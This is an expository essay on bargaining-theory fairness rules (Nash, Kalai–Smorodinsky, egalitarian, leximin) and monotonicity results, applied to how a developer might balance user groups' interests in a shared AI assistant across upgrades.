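Bigelow and Anbarci (1993), in *Non-dictatorial, Pareto-monotonic, cooperative bargaining*, showed that a rule for two parties must be a dictatorship if it satisfies a condition they call Pareto-monotonicity, is weakly Pareto optimal and scale invariant, and never leaves a party below its disagreement payoff. Such a rule maximizes one party's payoff and guarantees the other only that it won't end up worse off than without an agreement.

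We can reach the same conclusion for strong monotonicity. We put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and start with rectangles, where the groups have no conflict. Changing the units can turn any rectangle into any other, so scale invariance implies that the fraction of its maximum that each group gets is the same in every rectangle. Weak Pareto optimality implies that at least one of the two groups' fractions is 1. We can assume it is A's and call B's fraction v.

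Now suppose the groups are in complete conflict, so the feasible set is the triangle of points where their payoffs add up to at most 1. This triangle contains the rectangle in which A can get up to 0.99 and B up to 0.01. By strong monotonicity, A gets at least 0.99 in the triangle, which leaves at most 0.01 for B. But the triangle also contains the rectangle in which A can get up to 0.01 and B up to 0.99, so B gets at least 0.99v. Therefore v is at most about 0.01, and repeating the argument with numbers closer and closer to 1 in place of 0.99 shows that v must be 0.

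B therefore gets nothing in any rectangle, even though giving B its maximum wouldn't reduce A's payoff. Every other feasible set lies inside a rectangle, so by strong monotonicity B gets nothing in those sets either. Weak Pareto optimality then gives A its ideal payoff. Dictatorship satisfies all the conditions, since A's ideal payoff can't fall when the set grows and B always gets nothing.

Gürsel Tapkı (2010), in *Decision Analysis in Competitive and Cooperative Environments*, gets around this by changing how the problem is described. Nash's model has a single disagreement point, no matter who refuses. In real negotiations, the outcome often depends on who walks out. A strike and a lockout both end wage talks, but they can leave the firm and the union with quite different payoffs. Gürsel Tapkı therefore uses a separate disagreement point for each party that might refuse, and shows that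 some rules for these richer problems are both scale invariant and strongly monotonic. One of them, the Cardinal Egalitarian rule, also treats the parties symmetrically.

This is possible because the problem now includes two different disagreement payoffs for each party. These fix the zero and the unit of that party's scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. To try this with the two groups of users, a developer would need to know what each group would get if A refused the shared assistant and what each would get if B refused. Those payoffs would have to stay the same from one model to the next, and they may be no easier to find out than a common scale.

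Some economists see the need for a common scale as a reason to reject the rule. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, finds the egalitarian solution "hard to justify on behavioral grounds" because it isn't scale invariant, and concludes that strong monotonicity is too strong a requirement. The reasoning is that real bargainers respond only to their own preferences, which don't come with a common unit. Driesen disagrees and cites a 1974 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which the subjects did compare utilities. Driesen argues that people who take turns making concessions may well consider how much the other side's concession was worth. The dispute matters less for a developer, who can choose a scale along with the rule.

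### Rescaling the scores for every model

The easiest scale to choose destroys the guarantee. Suppose the developer gives each group a satisfaction score from 0 to 1, where 0 is the disagreement payoff and 1 is the best the current model could do for that group, and equalizes the scores because they look comparable. Each score is the group's gain divided by its largest possible gain, and equalizing those ratios is the KS rule. If the developer recalculates the scores for each new model, it has switched from the egalitarian rule to KS without deciding to.

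In the first section's example, the old assistant could give both groups a gain of 1. The upgrade added a behavior worth 2 to A and 0 to B, and the KS solution moved to (1.33, 0.67), so B lost a third of its gain. The scores are also misleading, since both fall from 1 to 0.67 even though A is better off.

Chen and Maskin suggest a scale that avoids this. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome each bargainer could have under any possible technology. The scale then doesn't change when the technology improves, and nobody has to judge whether one bargainer is better off than the other.

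Suppose that, in the original units, the best conceivable assistant would be worth 4 to A and 2 to B. Equal scores then mean that A gains twice as much as B, so in the original units the rule is a proportional solution. It picks (1, 0.5) with the old assistant and (1.33, 0.67) with the new one. The recalculated scores led to the same point, but now both groups gain by moving there. KS also divides gains in a ratio, but it resets the ratio whenever the ideal payoffs change, and this reset causes B's loss.

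Nobody knows what the best possible assistant would be worth, and each group has a reason to exaggerate, because a higher ceiling makes its present gains look smaller and entitles it to more. If B could convince the developer that its ceiling was also 4, it would get 1 instead of 0.5 with the old assistant. Ceilings may also turn out to be wrong. Suppose that after the upgrade A discovers a use for assistants that raises its ceiling from 4 to 8, and the developer corrects the scale. The ratio becomes four to one, the compromise moves from (1.33, 0.67) to (1.6, 0.4), and B loses 40 percent of its gain even though the assistant's capabilities have not changed.

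The guarantee holds as long as the scale never changes, even if the ceilings are wrong. A developer could fix the units with the first model, so that a score of 1 permanently means the best that model could do for a group, and let later scores rise above 1. This requires no guesses about future technology, but it makes every later compromise depend on what the first model happened to be good at. In the example, the groups would stay at (1, 1), and A would gain nothing from an upgrade that doubled A's ideal payoff.

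## When does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution protect a group, and when does it not?

Under the KS solution, every group gets the same fraction of its ideal payoff. An upgrade can raise a group's ideal payoff while lowering this common fraction. The group loses if the fall in the fraction outweighs the rise in its ideal payoff.

### Why two groups that want this protection end up with KS

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that for two groups, KS is the only rule that is Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and individually monotonic. Kıbrıs gives a version of the proof that works like the one for the egalitarian rule. By scale invariance, we can choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and both ideal payoffs are 1. The KS solution of S then gives each group the same payoff, k. If S is comprehensive, it contains the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). This smaller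 set is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must pick (k, k) there. S has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each group gets at least k in S too. Since (k, k) is Pareto optimal in S, no other feasible point gives both groups that much, so the rule must pick (k, k) in S.

The last step uses the fact that, with two groups, A cannot get more than k while B still gets k. Suppose A could, and k is less than 1. Then mixing in a small enough chance of the behavior that gives B its ideal payoff would raise B above k and still leave A above k. The common fraction could then be higher than k, which contradicts the definition of KS. With a third group this argument fails, because the behavior that is best for B may be bad for C.

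### Which upgrades are safe

For any number of groups with comprehensive feasible sets and disagreement payoffs set to zero, let k and k′ be the common fraction before and after the upgrade, and let gᵢ be the factor by which the upgrade multiplies group i's ideal payoff. An expansion can't lower ideal payoffs, so gᵢ is at least 1. The upgrade multiplies group i's payoff by gᵢ × k′/k, so the group loses exactly when the fraction falls by a larger factor than its ideal payoff rises. For example, if the fraction falls by 20 percent, a group's ideal payoff must rise by at least 25 percent for it to avoid a loss.

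The new fraction k′ is at least k/g, where g is the largest of the factors gᵢ. If every group got exactly k/g of its new ideal payoff after the upgrade, none would have more than before. That outcome is feasible, because the old compromise is still feasible and a comprehensive set also contains any outcome that gives every group the same or less. The group whose ideal payoff grows by the largest factor therefore never loses.

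| Effect of the upgrade on ideal payoffs | Groups that cannot lose under KS |
|---|---|
| none | all |
| raises all of them by the same factor | all |
| raises only one group's | that group |
| raises them by different factors | the group with the largest factor |

The first row is restricted monotonicity and the third is individual monotonicity. In the second row, a general improvement is safe even if the ideal payoffs double, as long as they all do.

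*Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) gives a reason to treat proportional changes as neutral. Suppose two parties have agreed on (0.6, 0.4) when each could have had at most 1, and both maximums then fall to 0.8. Both parties can now claim less, but neither has lost more than the other, so the old compromise still looks fair. The same reasoning applies when both maximums rise in proportion.

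### A new ability that only one group values

The KS solution can leave a group worse off when an upgrade raises the groups' ideal payoffs unequally. In the first section's example, an upgrade added a behavior worth 2 to A and nothing to B, and KS moved from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.67). The new behavior could be writing essays that argue A's side of each contested topic. A gains because its ideal payoff doubled while the common fraction fell only from 1 to ⅔. B's ideal payoff didn't change, so its payoff fell with the fraction. The KS solution is equivalent to a lottery in which the one-sided essays have one chance in three. The Nash solution, which Kalai and Smorodinsky criticized, stays at (1, 1), so B would have been better off under it.

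B's loss depends on how much the new ability conflicts with what B wants. The outcomes below assume the new behavior is worth 2 to A and q to B.

| Value of the new behavior to B (q) | KS (A, B) | Nash (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| ½ | (1.50, 0.75) | (1.50, 0.75) |
| ⅔ | (1.60, 0.80) | (2.00, 0.67) |
| 1 | (2.00, 1.00) | (2.00, 1.00) |

The egalitarian solution is (1, 1) in every row. If A can use its new ability at no loss to B, as in the last row, A gets the whole benefit under KS and B's payoff stays the same. In every other row B loses under KS, but it loses less the more it likes the new behavior. This follows from restricted monotonicity, because raising q up to 1 enlarges the feasible set without changing either ideal payoff. So if a developer makes a new ability more acceptable to B, that change cannot hurt B under KS, but it can under the Nash solution.

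### How much B can lose

The worst case for two groups is the same as under the Nash solution. For each group, some behavior gives it its ideal payoff and leaves the other at least its disagreement payoff. A fair coin toss between these two behaviors gives each group at least half of its ideal payoff, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both groups the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, also gives each at least half. B's payoff before the upgrade was at most its old ideal payoff, and its ideal payoff doesn't fall, so B keeps at least half of its gain. With n groups, an n-way lottery shows in the same way that each group keeps at least 1/n. Both limits also hold over a whole sequence of upgrades, as they do under the Nash solution.

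With two groups, A and B, if the upgrade multiplies A's ideal payoff by m and leaves B's unchanged, B keeps at least m/(2m − 1) of its gain. B keeps exactly this fraction when the old assistant could give both groups their ideal payoffs at once and the new behavior is worth nothing to B.

| Factor by which A's ideal payoff grows (m) | Least share of its gain B keeps |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 92% |
| 2 | 67% |
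| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 50.3% |

The Nash solution has a limit of the same form, but there m is the factor by which A's actual gain grows, rather than A's maximum possible gain as under KS.

### Should an ability count if nobody uses it?

B can lose even when the assistant makes no use of its new ability, unlike in the essay example. An example is a pair of sets that Driesen borrows from Luce and Raiffa's discussion of the Nash solution. In both sets, the groups' payoffs add up to at most 1. The old assistant can give A at most ½, while the upgraded one can give either group the full 1.

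With the old assistant, B's ideal payoff is twice A's, so the KS solution is (⅓, ⅔). With the new one, the ideal payoffs are equal, so the KS solution is (½, ½), and B loses a quarter of its gain. The old assistant could already produce (½, ½). The upgrade only added options that favor A more than (½, ½) does, and adding them raised A's payoff even though none of them was chosen. The Nash and egalitarian solutions are (½, ½) with both assistants.

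B could reasonably object to losing out because of options that the assistant will never use. A could reply that the earlier outcome was the unfair one, since A got half as much as B only because of a limitation in the old software. If we take the second outcome as the standard, B had been getting too much, and the upgrade corrected that.

The disagreement is about whether a group's best possible outcome should affect what it gets. Luce and Raiffa thought that people enter negotiations with aspirations and that the most they could get affects what they settle for. Some experiments support this as a description of behavior. Roth notes that Crott proposed the KS rule in 1971 on the basis of experiments, four years before Kalai and Smorodinsky published their theorem. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies compromises between agents that cannot communicate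 and rejects the idea as a standard of fairness. Treutlein thinks fairness between two parties means dividing the gains equally or according to differences in power, rather than rewarding whoever has the better options.

The case for counting ideal payoffs seems weaker for a shared assistant than in ordinary bargaining. A union that could do very well under some contracts may hold out for more, and a mediator who ignores this may not get an agreement. The developer doesn't face quite the same problem, because it chooses the rule before it knows which abilities the assistant will gain. It can ask directly whether A's claim on the assistant should grow whenever the assistant becomes able to do something extreme for A.

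### Three or more groups

With three groups, even restricted monotonicity conflicts with Pareto optimality. Suppose groups A, B and C share an assistant, and each of its three possible behaviors completely satisfies two groups and gives the third nothing. Three different models can each perform two of these behaviors.

The first model's behaviors are worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to A, B and C. A and B disagree about which to use, but C gets 1 either way. A Pareto optimal rule can divide the chances between A and B in any way, but it must give C 1, because doing so takes nothing from A or B. The second model has (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the rule must give B 1. The third has (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the rule must give A 1. Each group can get 1 from every model, so the ideal point is always (1, 1, 1).

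Now suppose a fourth model can perform all three behaviors. Its ideal point is also (1, 1, 1), and its feasible set contains those of the other three models. Restricted monotonicity requires that C get at least what it got from the first model, B at least what it got from the second, and A at least what it got from the third, so all three groups would have to get 1. But each behavior satisfies only two groups, so the three payoffs can't add up to more than 2.

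Roth proved in 1979 that for three or more parties, no rule is Pareto optimal, symmetric and restrictedly monotonic. His proof needs only one of the smaller models. Symmetry gives each group ⅔ with the fourth model, so C loses a third when that model replaces the first. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2015) shows that the result holds even without symmetry, so favoring one of the groups doesn't help. Comparing the four models is enough to prove the 2015 result for three groups, and adding groups that get 1 from every behavior extends the proof to more.

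Whatever Pareto optimal rule the developer uses, there is an upgrade that reduces some group's gain by at least a third without changing anyone's ideal payoff. The payoffs from the fourth model add up to at most 2, so some group gets at most ⅔, and that group got 1 from one of the earlier models.

This situation can't arise with only two groups. If B gets its ideal payoff at every Pareto optimal point, and A's ideal payoff is achievable, then both can have their ideal payoffs at once and there is no conflict. With a third group, one group can be satisfied because it has no stake in the dispute between the other two. C was in that position with the first model. The upgrade made it possible to satisfy A and B together, which gave C a stake in the dispute.

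### Keeping KS and accepting waste

Plain KS avoids the impossibility by giving up full Pareto optimality. It gives every group ½ with each of the first three models and ⅔ with the fourth, so no group loses. With the first model, though, C gets only half of what it could have without making anyone else worse off.

*Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) describes a similar case with five alternatives, worth (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) to A, B and C. A coin toss between the last two gives (1, ½, ½), but the KS solution is (½, ½, ½). The developer could produce that outcome with a lottery that gives equal chances to (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Half the time, the assistant would then adopt a behavior that gives A nothing, although another behavior would have satisfied A and been just as good for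 B and C.

The waste can grow with the number of groups. Suppose there are ten groups, and each available behavior fully satisfies A and exactly one of the other nine. If those nine share equally, each can get at most 1/9, so KS gives A 1/9 too, even though every available behavior would fully satisfy A.

Without comprehensiveness, KS may leave everyone no better off than with no agreement. Roth considers the first model's two behaviors without the option of holding back C's payoff, so the only available lotteries are between those behaviors and no agreement. C's payoff is always the sum of A's and B's, so the three can be equal, as KS requires here, only if all of them are zero. KS therefore picks the disagreement point, although C could have had 1 while A and B had ½ each. A developer can usually avoid this by declining some of C's requests, though it would be strange to do that just to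 satisfy a fairness rule.

This waste allows every guarantee in the table of safe upgrades to hold for any number of groups, and each of the n groups gets at least 1/n of its ideal payoff. Treutlein reports that Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch (2018) characterize the solution using this 1/n guarantee, individual monotonicity, and a limited form of independence that applies only when all ideal payoffs shrink in the same proportion. Treutlein lists full Pareto optimality among the other conditions, but for three or more groups this can only mean weak Pareto optimality, since individual monotonicity implies restricted monotonicity.

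### Imai's leximin version

The other option is to remove the waste and accept a weaker guarantee. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) does this by applying leximin to the groups' fractions of their ideal payoffs instead of to their gains. The fractions rise together until some group can't get any more, and that point is the plain KS solution. With two groups the procedure ends there, so the two rules are the same.

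| Behaviors the model can perform | Plain KS (A, B, C) | Imai's version (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (½, ½, ½) | (½, 1, ½) |
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½) | (1, ½, ½) |
| all three | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) |

Imai proved that this is the only rule that satisfies five properties. The first three are Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives, restricted to deletions that leave the ideal point unchanged. The fifth is a weaker form of individual monotonicity, which protects a group only if the expansion doesn't change which combinations of payoffs the other groups can have among themselves.

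With two groups, each faces only one other group, whose possible payoffs run up to its ideal payoff, so Imai's condition is the same as the 1975 one. With three groups, Imai's condition is weaker. When the fourth model replaces the first, A's and B's ideal payoffs are still 1, but both groups can now get 1 at the same time. The condition therefore does not protect C, whose payoff under Imai's version falls from 1 to ⅔.

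The condition does protect C if an upgrade improves only what C can get. Suppose the new assistant gives better answers in C's language and nothing else changes. A and B can have exactly the combinations they had before, so C can't lose. An earlier discussion paper by Driesen describes the same property as meaning that no bargainer can gain by destroying some of its own utility. C therefore has no reason to sabotage the improvement. A and B may still have a reason to, since C's higher ideal payoff can reduce their shares, just as A's reduced B's in the essay example.

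Outside the protected cases, a group can lose a lot while the others gain little. Suppose the old assistant has two behaviors, worth (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) to groups A, B and C, so that Imai's version gives (1, ½, ½). An upgrade adds a behavior worth 0 to A and 0.55 to each of the others. No group's ideal payoff changes, but the outcome becomes (0.52, 0.52, 0.52). A loses almost half its payoff, while B and C each gain only 0.02. In the ten-group example, adding a behavior worth 0.12 to each of the nine and nothing to A would reduce A's payoff from 1 to 0.12 and raise the others' from 0.11 to 0.12.

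Even so, A seems to have little reason to prefer plain KS. In the three-group case, plain KS would have given A 0.50 before the upgrade and 0.52 after. A would have avoided the loss only by never having had the extra payoff. Imai's procedure starts from the KS solution and only adds to it, so with any given assistant every group gets at least as much as under plain KS. Plain KS is better for A only if losing something is worse than never having had it, for example because A has come to depend on the old assistant's behavior.

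Like leximin applied to gains, Imai's version still protects part of each group's payoff. If no ideal payoff changes, a group can lose only the part of its payoff above the first stop.

Neither guarantee requires the groups to count equally. Driesen characterizes a family of weighted versions in which the fractions rise at different speeds, for example in proportion to the number of users in each group. He shows that they all satisfy Imai's monotonicity condition. Imai's rule is the version with equal weights.

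The developer has to know the groups' utilities to apply any of these rules directly. Goel and Krishnaswamy designed a game that leads the parties to Imai's outcome even if the designer doesn't know their preferences. The parties propose outcomes and then choose between them two at a time, in a kind of knockout tournament. But the parties have to know one another's preferences, and each party's favorite outcome must give every other party only its disagreement payoff. The second assumption fails in the examples above where Imai's version differs from plain KS, because one behavior can satisfy two groups at once. Goel and Krishnaswamy suspect that no such game exists without that assumption.

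### What counts as the most a group could get

So far, a group's ideal payoff has been the most it can get from behaviors that give every other group at least its disagreement payoff. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, found that individual monotonicity is much more demanding if ideal payoffs are based on every feasible behavior, including those that some group would reject.

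Suppose the old assistant's behaviors are worth (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1) to A and B. B would rather have no assistant than accept the last one, but an even lottery between it and (1, 1) gives (1.5, 0), which is as good for B as having no assistant. A's ideal payoff in the usual sense is therefore 1.5, and KS picks (1.13, 0.75). An upgrade then adds a behavior worth (2, 0). A's ideal payoff rises to 2, and KS moves to (1.33, 0.67), so B loses. The usual individual monotonicity condition allows this because A's ideal payoff has changed. Chen's stronger condition counts all feasible behaviors, including those B would reject. By that measure, the most A could get was 2 both before and after the upgrade, so the condition requires that B not lose, and KS violates it.

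One could repair KS by using this broader maximum in the formula, a variant that Kıbrıs attributes to Kalai and Rosenthal (1978). The rule would then pick (1.2, 0.6) with the old assistant and (1.33, 0.67) with the new one, so both groups would gain. But B would get 0.6 instead of 0.75 with the old assistant, because the developer would be giving A credit for the assistant's worst behavior toward B, which B would never have accepted.

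Chen rules this out by requiring that the outcome not depend on behaviors that give any group less than its disagreement payoff. Leximin is then the only rule that also satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and the stronger individual monotonicity. This version of leximin applies to the groups' gains, as in the previous section, while Imai's applies to rescaled payoffs. In the example it gives (1, 1) before and after the upgrade, so neither group gains or loses. Under Chen's conditions, a rule that protects B from A's growing claims must again give up scale invariance, so the developer needs a common scale for the groups' gains.

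## Does it matter whether the groups divide resources or share one decision?

So far, an upgrade has meant any change that enlarges the set of possible payoffs. But quite different situations can produce the same set. Two groups may divide a resource, such as computer time, and each use only its own share. Or they may have to accept a single decision, as they do with a shared assistant. Under the Nash solution, a group can in general lose half its gain after an upgrade, but for some kinds of division no group ever loses.

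### A server with twice the processors

Suppose groups A and B own a server together and run separate jobs on it. Each of A's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 2 units of processing power, while each of B's needs 2 units of memory and 1 unit of processing power. A group's utility is the number of tasks it completes, x for A and y for B. If the server has 12 units of each resource, the memory limit is x + 2y ≤ 12 and the processing limit is 2x + y ≤ 12.

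Now the owners add 12 units of CPU. The processing limit becomes 2x + y ≤ 24, which holds whenever the memory limit does, so only the memory limit still constrains the groups. The table adds two rules to the familiar three. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the groups' gains, and the last rule gives each group half of every resource.

| Rule | Tasks with 12 RAM, 12 CPU (A, B) | Tasks with 12 RAM, 24 CPU (A, B) |
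|---|---|---|
| Nash and KS | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Utilitarian | (4, 4) | (12, 0) |
| Half of everything to each | (3, 3) | (6, 3) |

Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* gives this example with labor and machine hours instead of memory and processors, and with utilities twice as large. Under Nash and KS, B loses a quarter of its tasks because the server gained processors. Under the egalitarian rule, neither A nor B gains or loses, and the new processors go unused. The utilitarian rule gives A the whole server because each of A's tasks uses half as much memory as each of B's.

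We can explain B's loss by treating the server as a small market. Each group gets a budget of 12 points, and we look for prices at which the groups' purchases fit the server's capacity. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) points out that this procedure leads to the Nash solution for a broad class of preferences that includes these. With the old server, a unit of either resource costs 1 point, so every task costs 3 points and each group can afford four. With the new server, CPU is so plentiful that its price falls to zero, and the price of RAM rises to 2 points. Each of A's tasks now costs 2 points and each of B's costs 4, so A can afford six and B only three.

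The extra CPU made memory more expensive because the two are complements, meaning each is useful only with the other. B's tasks need a lot of memory, so the higher price hurts B.

### Why no rule for dividing goods can do everything

In fair division, the counterpart of the monotonicity conditions is resource monotonicity, which requires that nobody loses when there is more to share. In *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988), Hervé Moulin and William Thomson proved that no rule satisfies resource monotonicity and Pareto optimality while also guaranteeing that everyone does at least as well as with an equal share of everything.

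The server example shows the conflict. If each group got half of a server with 12 RAM and 24 CPU, A could complete six tasks and B three. Those nine tasks use up all the memory, so a rule that guarantees both groups at least this much must pick exactly (6, 3). By the same reasoning, it must pick (3, 6) for a server with 24 RAM and 12 CPU. The original server is smaller than both of these. Resource monotonicity therefore allows each group at most three tasks on it, because B gets three on the server with more CPU and A gets three on the server with more RAM. But (4, 4) is feasible on the original server, so the rule isn't Pareto optimal.

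Every rule in the table that treats the groups alike has a drawback. Nash and KS violate resource monotonicity. Halving the resources wastes part of the original server. The egalitarian rule gives A four tasks on the improved server, fewer than the six A would get by taking half the server and leaving.

Thomson (2007) reports in *Fair Allocation Rules* that the conflict remains even if the rule only has to make each person as well off as they would be with some fixed percentage of the total, however small. The smaller the percentage, the more lopsided the needs have to be for the argument to work. For a guarantee of 1 percent, it would work if A's tasks required the two resources in the proportion 1 to 100 and B's in the proportion 100 to 1.

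Rules that equalize gains avoid the problem because they don't guarantee anyone a particular share of the goods. Thomson describes a family of these rules, which can use any continuous measure of each person's welfare that is zero when the person gets nothing. Each rule gives everyone the highest possible equal level of its measure.

### Goods whose values add up

The conflict depends on complements. Bogomolnaia and Moulin study the case without them, where the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its parts. They think this is realistic when siblings divide heirlooms or managers divide office space, because most people can't say how much they value every combination. Websites such as Spliddit ask users to divide 100 points among the items and treat the points as utilities.

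With such additive utilities, the Nash solution is resource monotonic for any number of people. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) proves the same for a "cake", a resource such as land or broadcasting time whose parts are worth different amounts to different people. One of its proofs uses prices, as we did for the server, where the price of memory doubled. When the cake grows, by contrast, the price of every old part stays the same or falls. Everyone has the same budget as before and can still afford their old piece, so nobody ends up worse off.

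The Nash solution is therefore Pareto optimal and resource monotonic, and it gives each of n people at least 1/n of the total value by their own estimate. These three properties conflict in general. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai compare the Nash solution with other rules that maximize the sum of a function of each person's utility. Such a rule is resource monotonic exactly when the function is concave, which means that an extra unit of utility never counts for more when it goes to someone who already has more. The utilitarian rule is also resource monotonic, but Nash is the only rule of this kind that also guarantees everyone at least 1/n.

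Leximin applied to gains is resource monotonic here too, but it can leave someone with less than 1/n of the cake's value to them. In one of their examples, two people each value the first slice at 12 and the second at 0, while a third person values the slices at 21 and 9. Leximin splits the first slice between the first two people and gives the second slice to the third person, for whom it is worth 30 percent of the cake, less than one third.

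KS does worse than Nash, but only with three or more groups. With two groups, KS is safe. In the old division, both groups get the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, which here means the value of all the goods together. When a good is added and the old division stays fixed, giving A the whole new good can't lower A's fraction or raise B's, and the reverse holds if B gets it all. Some split in between therefore makes the fractions equal again without either group giving anything up. KS picks that common fraction or a higher one, so neither group loses.

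With three groups, the new good may be valuable to two of them at once. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example, shown here with the values for groups A, B and C:

| Good | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| third | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| fourth (new) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At first, each group gets the good it values most, which is worth 60 percent of its ideal payoff. When the fourth good arrives, the Nash solution leaves the old division in place and splits the new good between B and C, for payoffs of (3, 5, 5). But the ideal payoff for B and C is now 9, so each gets only 56 percent of it, while A still gets 60 percent. KS takes 4/59 of the first good from A and divides it between B and C so that all three groups get the same percentage. The payoffs become (2.80, 5.03, 5.03). A loses 7 percent of its payoff because of a good it has no use for, and B and C, which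 already gained a lot from that good, get part of A's as well.

The Nash solution can still fail to reward someone for being easy to please. In another of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's examples, three people each want a different good, and a fourth person likes all three goods equally. The Nash solution gives each of the first three people three quarters of their favorite good. The fourth person gets a quarter of every good, which is no better than an equal division. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept this as a valid objection, but answer that the KS-style rule, which would give that person half of every good, is too generous.

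Thomson reports that the equal-budget market is resource monotonic beyond the additive case if people want more of every good as they get richer and a rise in one good's price never makes them want less of another. The server example fails the second condition because when the price of memory rises, a group buys less memory and so needs less processing.

Monotonicity can also fail in less extreme cases than the server. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) considers people who each need a single connected piece, as a job might need one uninterrupted block of time on a machine. Under this constraint, no rule that is Pareto optimal and guarantees everyone 1/n is resource monotonic, even for two people.

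### Better technology instead of more resources

Progress can also mean that people get more out of the same resources. Chen and Maskin, whose two agents each use their share of the inputs in their own production, combine the condition that better technology harm neither agent with two others: the division must be Pareto optimal, and agents with identical technologies must get equal utilities. The egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies all three. (They consider only problems in which one agent can always gain something if the other gives something up, which excludes the egalitarian rule's worst waste. They leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two agents.)

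Giving each agent half of the inputs satisfies every condition except Pareto optimality. Each agent's output depends only on its own half and its own technology, so an improvement can't hurt anyone. But halving can be wasteful if production has increasing returns. For example, if each agent's output is the square of its share of a single input, halving gives each agent ¼, while tossing a coin for the whole input gives each an expected output of ½. If there is only one input and no increasing returns, halving is also efficient, so the egalitarian rule is no longer the only one that satisfies every condition.

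Chen and Maskin's theorem rules out repairing this by starting from equal halves and then dividing any further gain equally. With the old server, equal halves give (3, 3), and sharing the remaining gain leads to (4, 4). With the new one, equal halves give (6, 3), which leaves no further gain to share, so B loses a task.

Their condition is weaker than strong monotonicity because it concerns technologies, which a utility diagram doesn't show. In one of their examples, two agents split a unit of input in half. B's technology is good at using small amounts and turns B's half into ¾. Then A's technology becomes twice as productive while B's deteriorates, so B gets only ½ from the same half. In the diagram, this change is an expansion, so strong monotonicity requires that B not lose. But B's technology got worse, which seems a good reason for B to have less.

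Welfarism is the assumption that only the utility diagram matters. The economist John Roemer tried to do without it by defining rules directly for economies in which people divide goods. He derived the egalitarian rule from resource monotonicity, Pareto optimality, symmetry, continuity and a consistency condition. The consistency condition requires that if some goods interest only one person, handing those out first does not change the final result. Chen and Maskin note that this condition implies welfarism in the economies Roemer studied. They could leave the condition out because they allowed for production.

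If people contribute their own work, the improvement can also be in one person's skill. Moulin describes two people who each divide 20 hours between growing corn and leisure, and who need corn and leisure in equal amounts. If each hour of work produces one unit of corn, both work 10 hours and have a utility of 10. Now A becomes twice as productive. The egalitarian rule and KS both give each person 12. The Nash solution gives A 10 and B 15, so B gets the entire benefit of A's added skill. Under this solution, A gains nothing until A's productivity has more than tripled. The utilitarian rule makes A work 13.3 hours and B none, which gives A 6.7 and B 20, a result Moulin calls the slavery of the talented.

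Yoshihara (2005), in *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, studies skill monotonicity, the requirement that nobody lose when people's skills improve. No bargaining rule satisfies it together with Pareto optimality, equal treatment of identical people and indifference to how intensely people feel. Dropping the last requirement again leads to the egalitarian rule. Keeping it requires weakening skill monotonicity, which Yoshihara does in two ways. The first version requires that nobody's utility change if people lose some skill but the chosen allocation stays feasible and efficient. This is close to Nash's independence axiom and leads to the Nash solution. The second protects people only if the best each could hope for stays the same, and it leads to KS. Yoshihara prefers the first, finding no particular ethical reason to protect people only when their best outcomes are unchanged.

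Whether KS seems fair may depend on what the utilities represent. In another of Moulin's examples, Ann and Bob share 10 grams of each of two vitamins. If Bob's body uses one vitamin only half as well as Ann's, KS gives Ann 11.4 and Bob 8.6. If Bob's body uses both as well as Ann's, KS gives each of them 10, so Ann would lose if Bob's health improved. The Nash and egalitarian solutions give each of them 10 in both cases. Moulin finds KS unappealing here, where utility measures a need, but plausible if the two are sharing meals at two restaurants and Bob merely likes one restaurant less.

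### One decision for everyone

A shared assistant differs from all these cases because the groups don't divide its behavior. If a new good's value simply adds to that of the other goods, the groups can keep what they have and divide the new good as well. But a shared assistant can adopt a new behavior only by giving up the old one for everyone at least some of the time.

Moulin's example of such a decision is where to put a public facility. People live evenly spread along a 22-mile road and want the facility close by. It can have only one site, so lotteries are not an option. At first it must be on the road, and the midpoint minimizes the longest trip, at 11 miles. Three side roads, where nobody lives, connect the main road to a junction. One is 4 miles long and starts at the midpoint. The other two are each 3 miles long and start 5 miles to either side of the midpoint. If the planners can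 also build on the side roads, the junction becomes the best site, because nobody lives more than 9 miles from it.

Everyone who lives less than 4 miles from the midpoint is now farther away. These residents occupy 8 of the 22 miles and make up 36 percent of the population. Those at the midpoint, who had no trip before, now travel 4 miles. The average trip falls only slightly, from 5.5 miles to 5.4. The utilitarian rule also moves the facility to the junction, so these residents would lose under that rule too.

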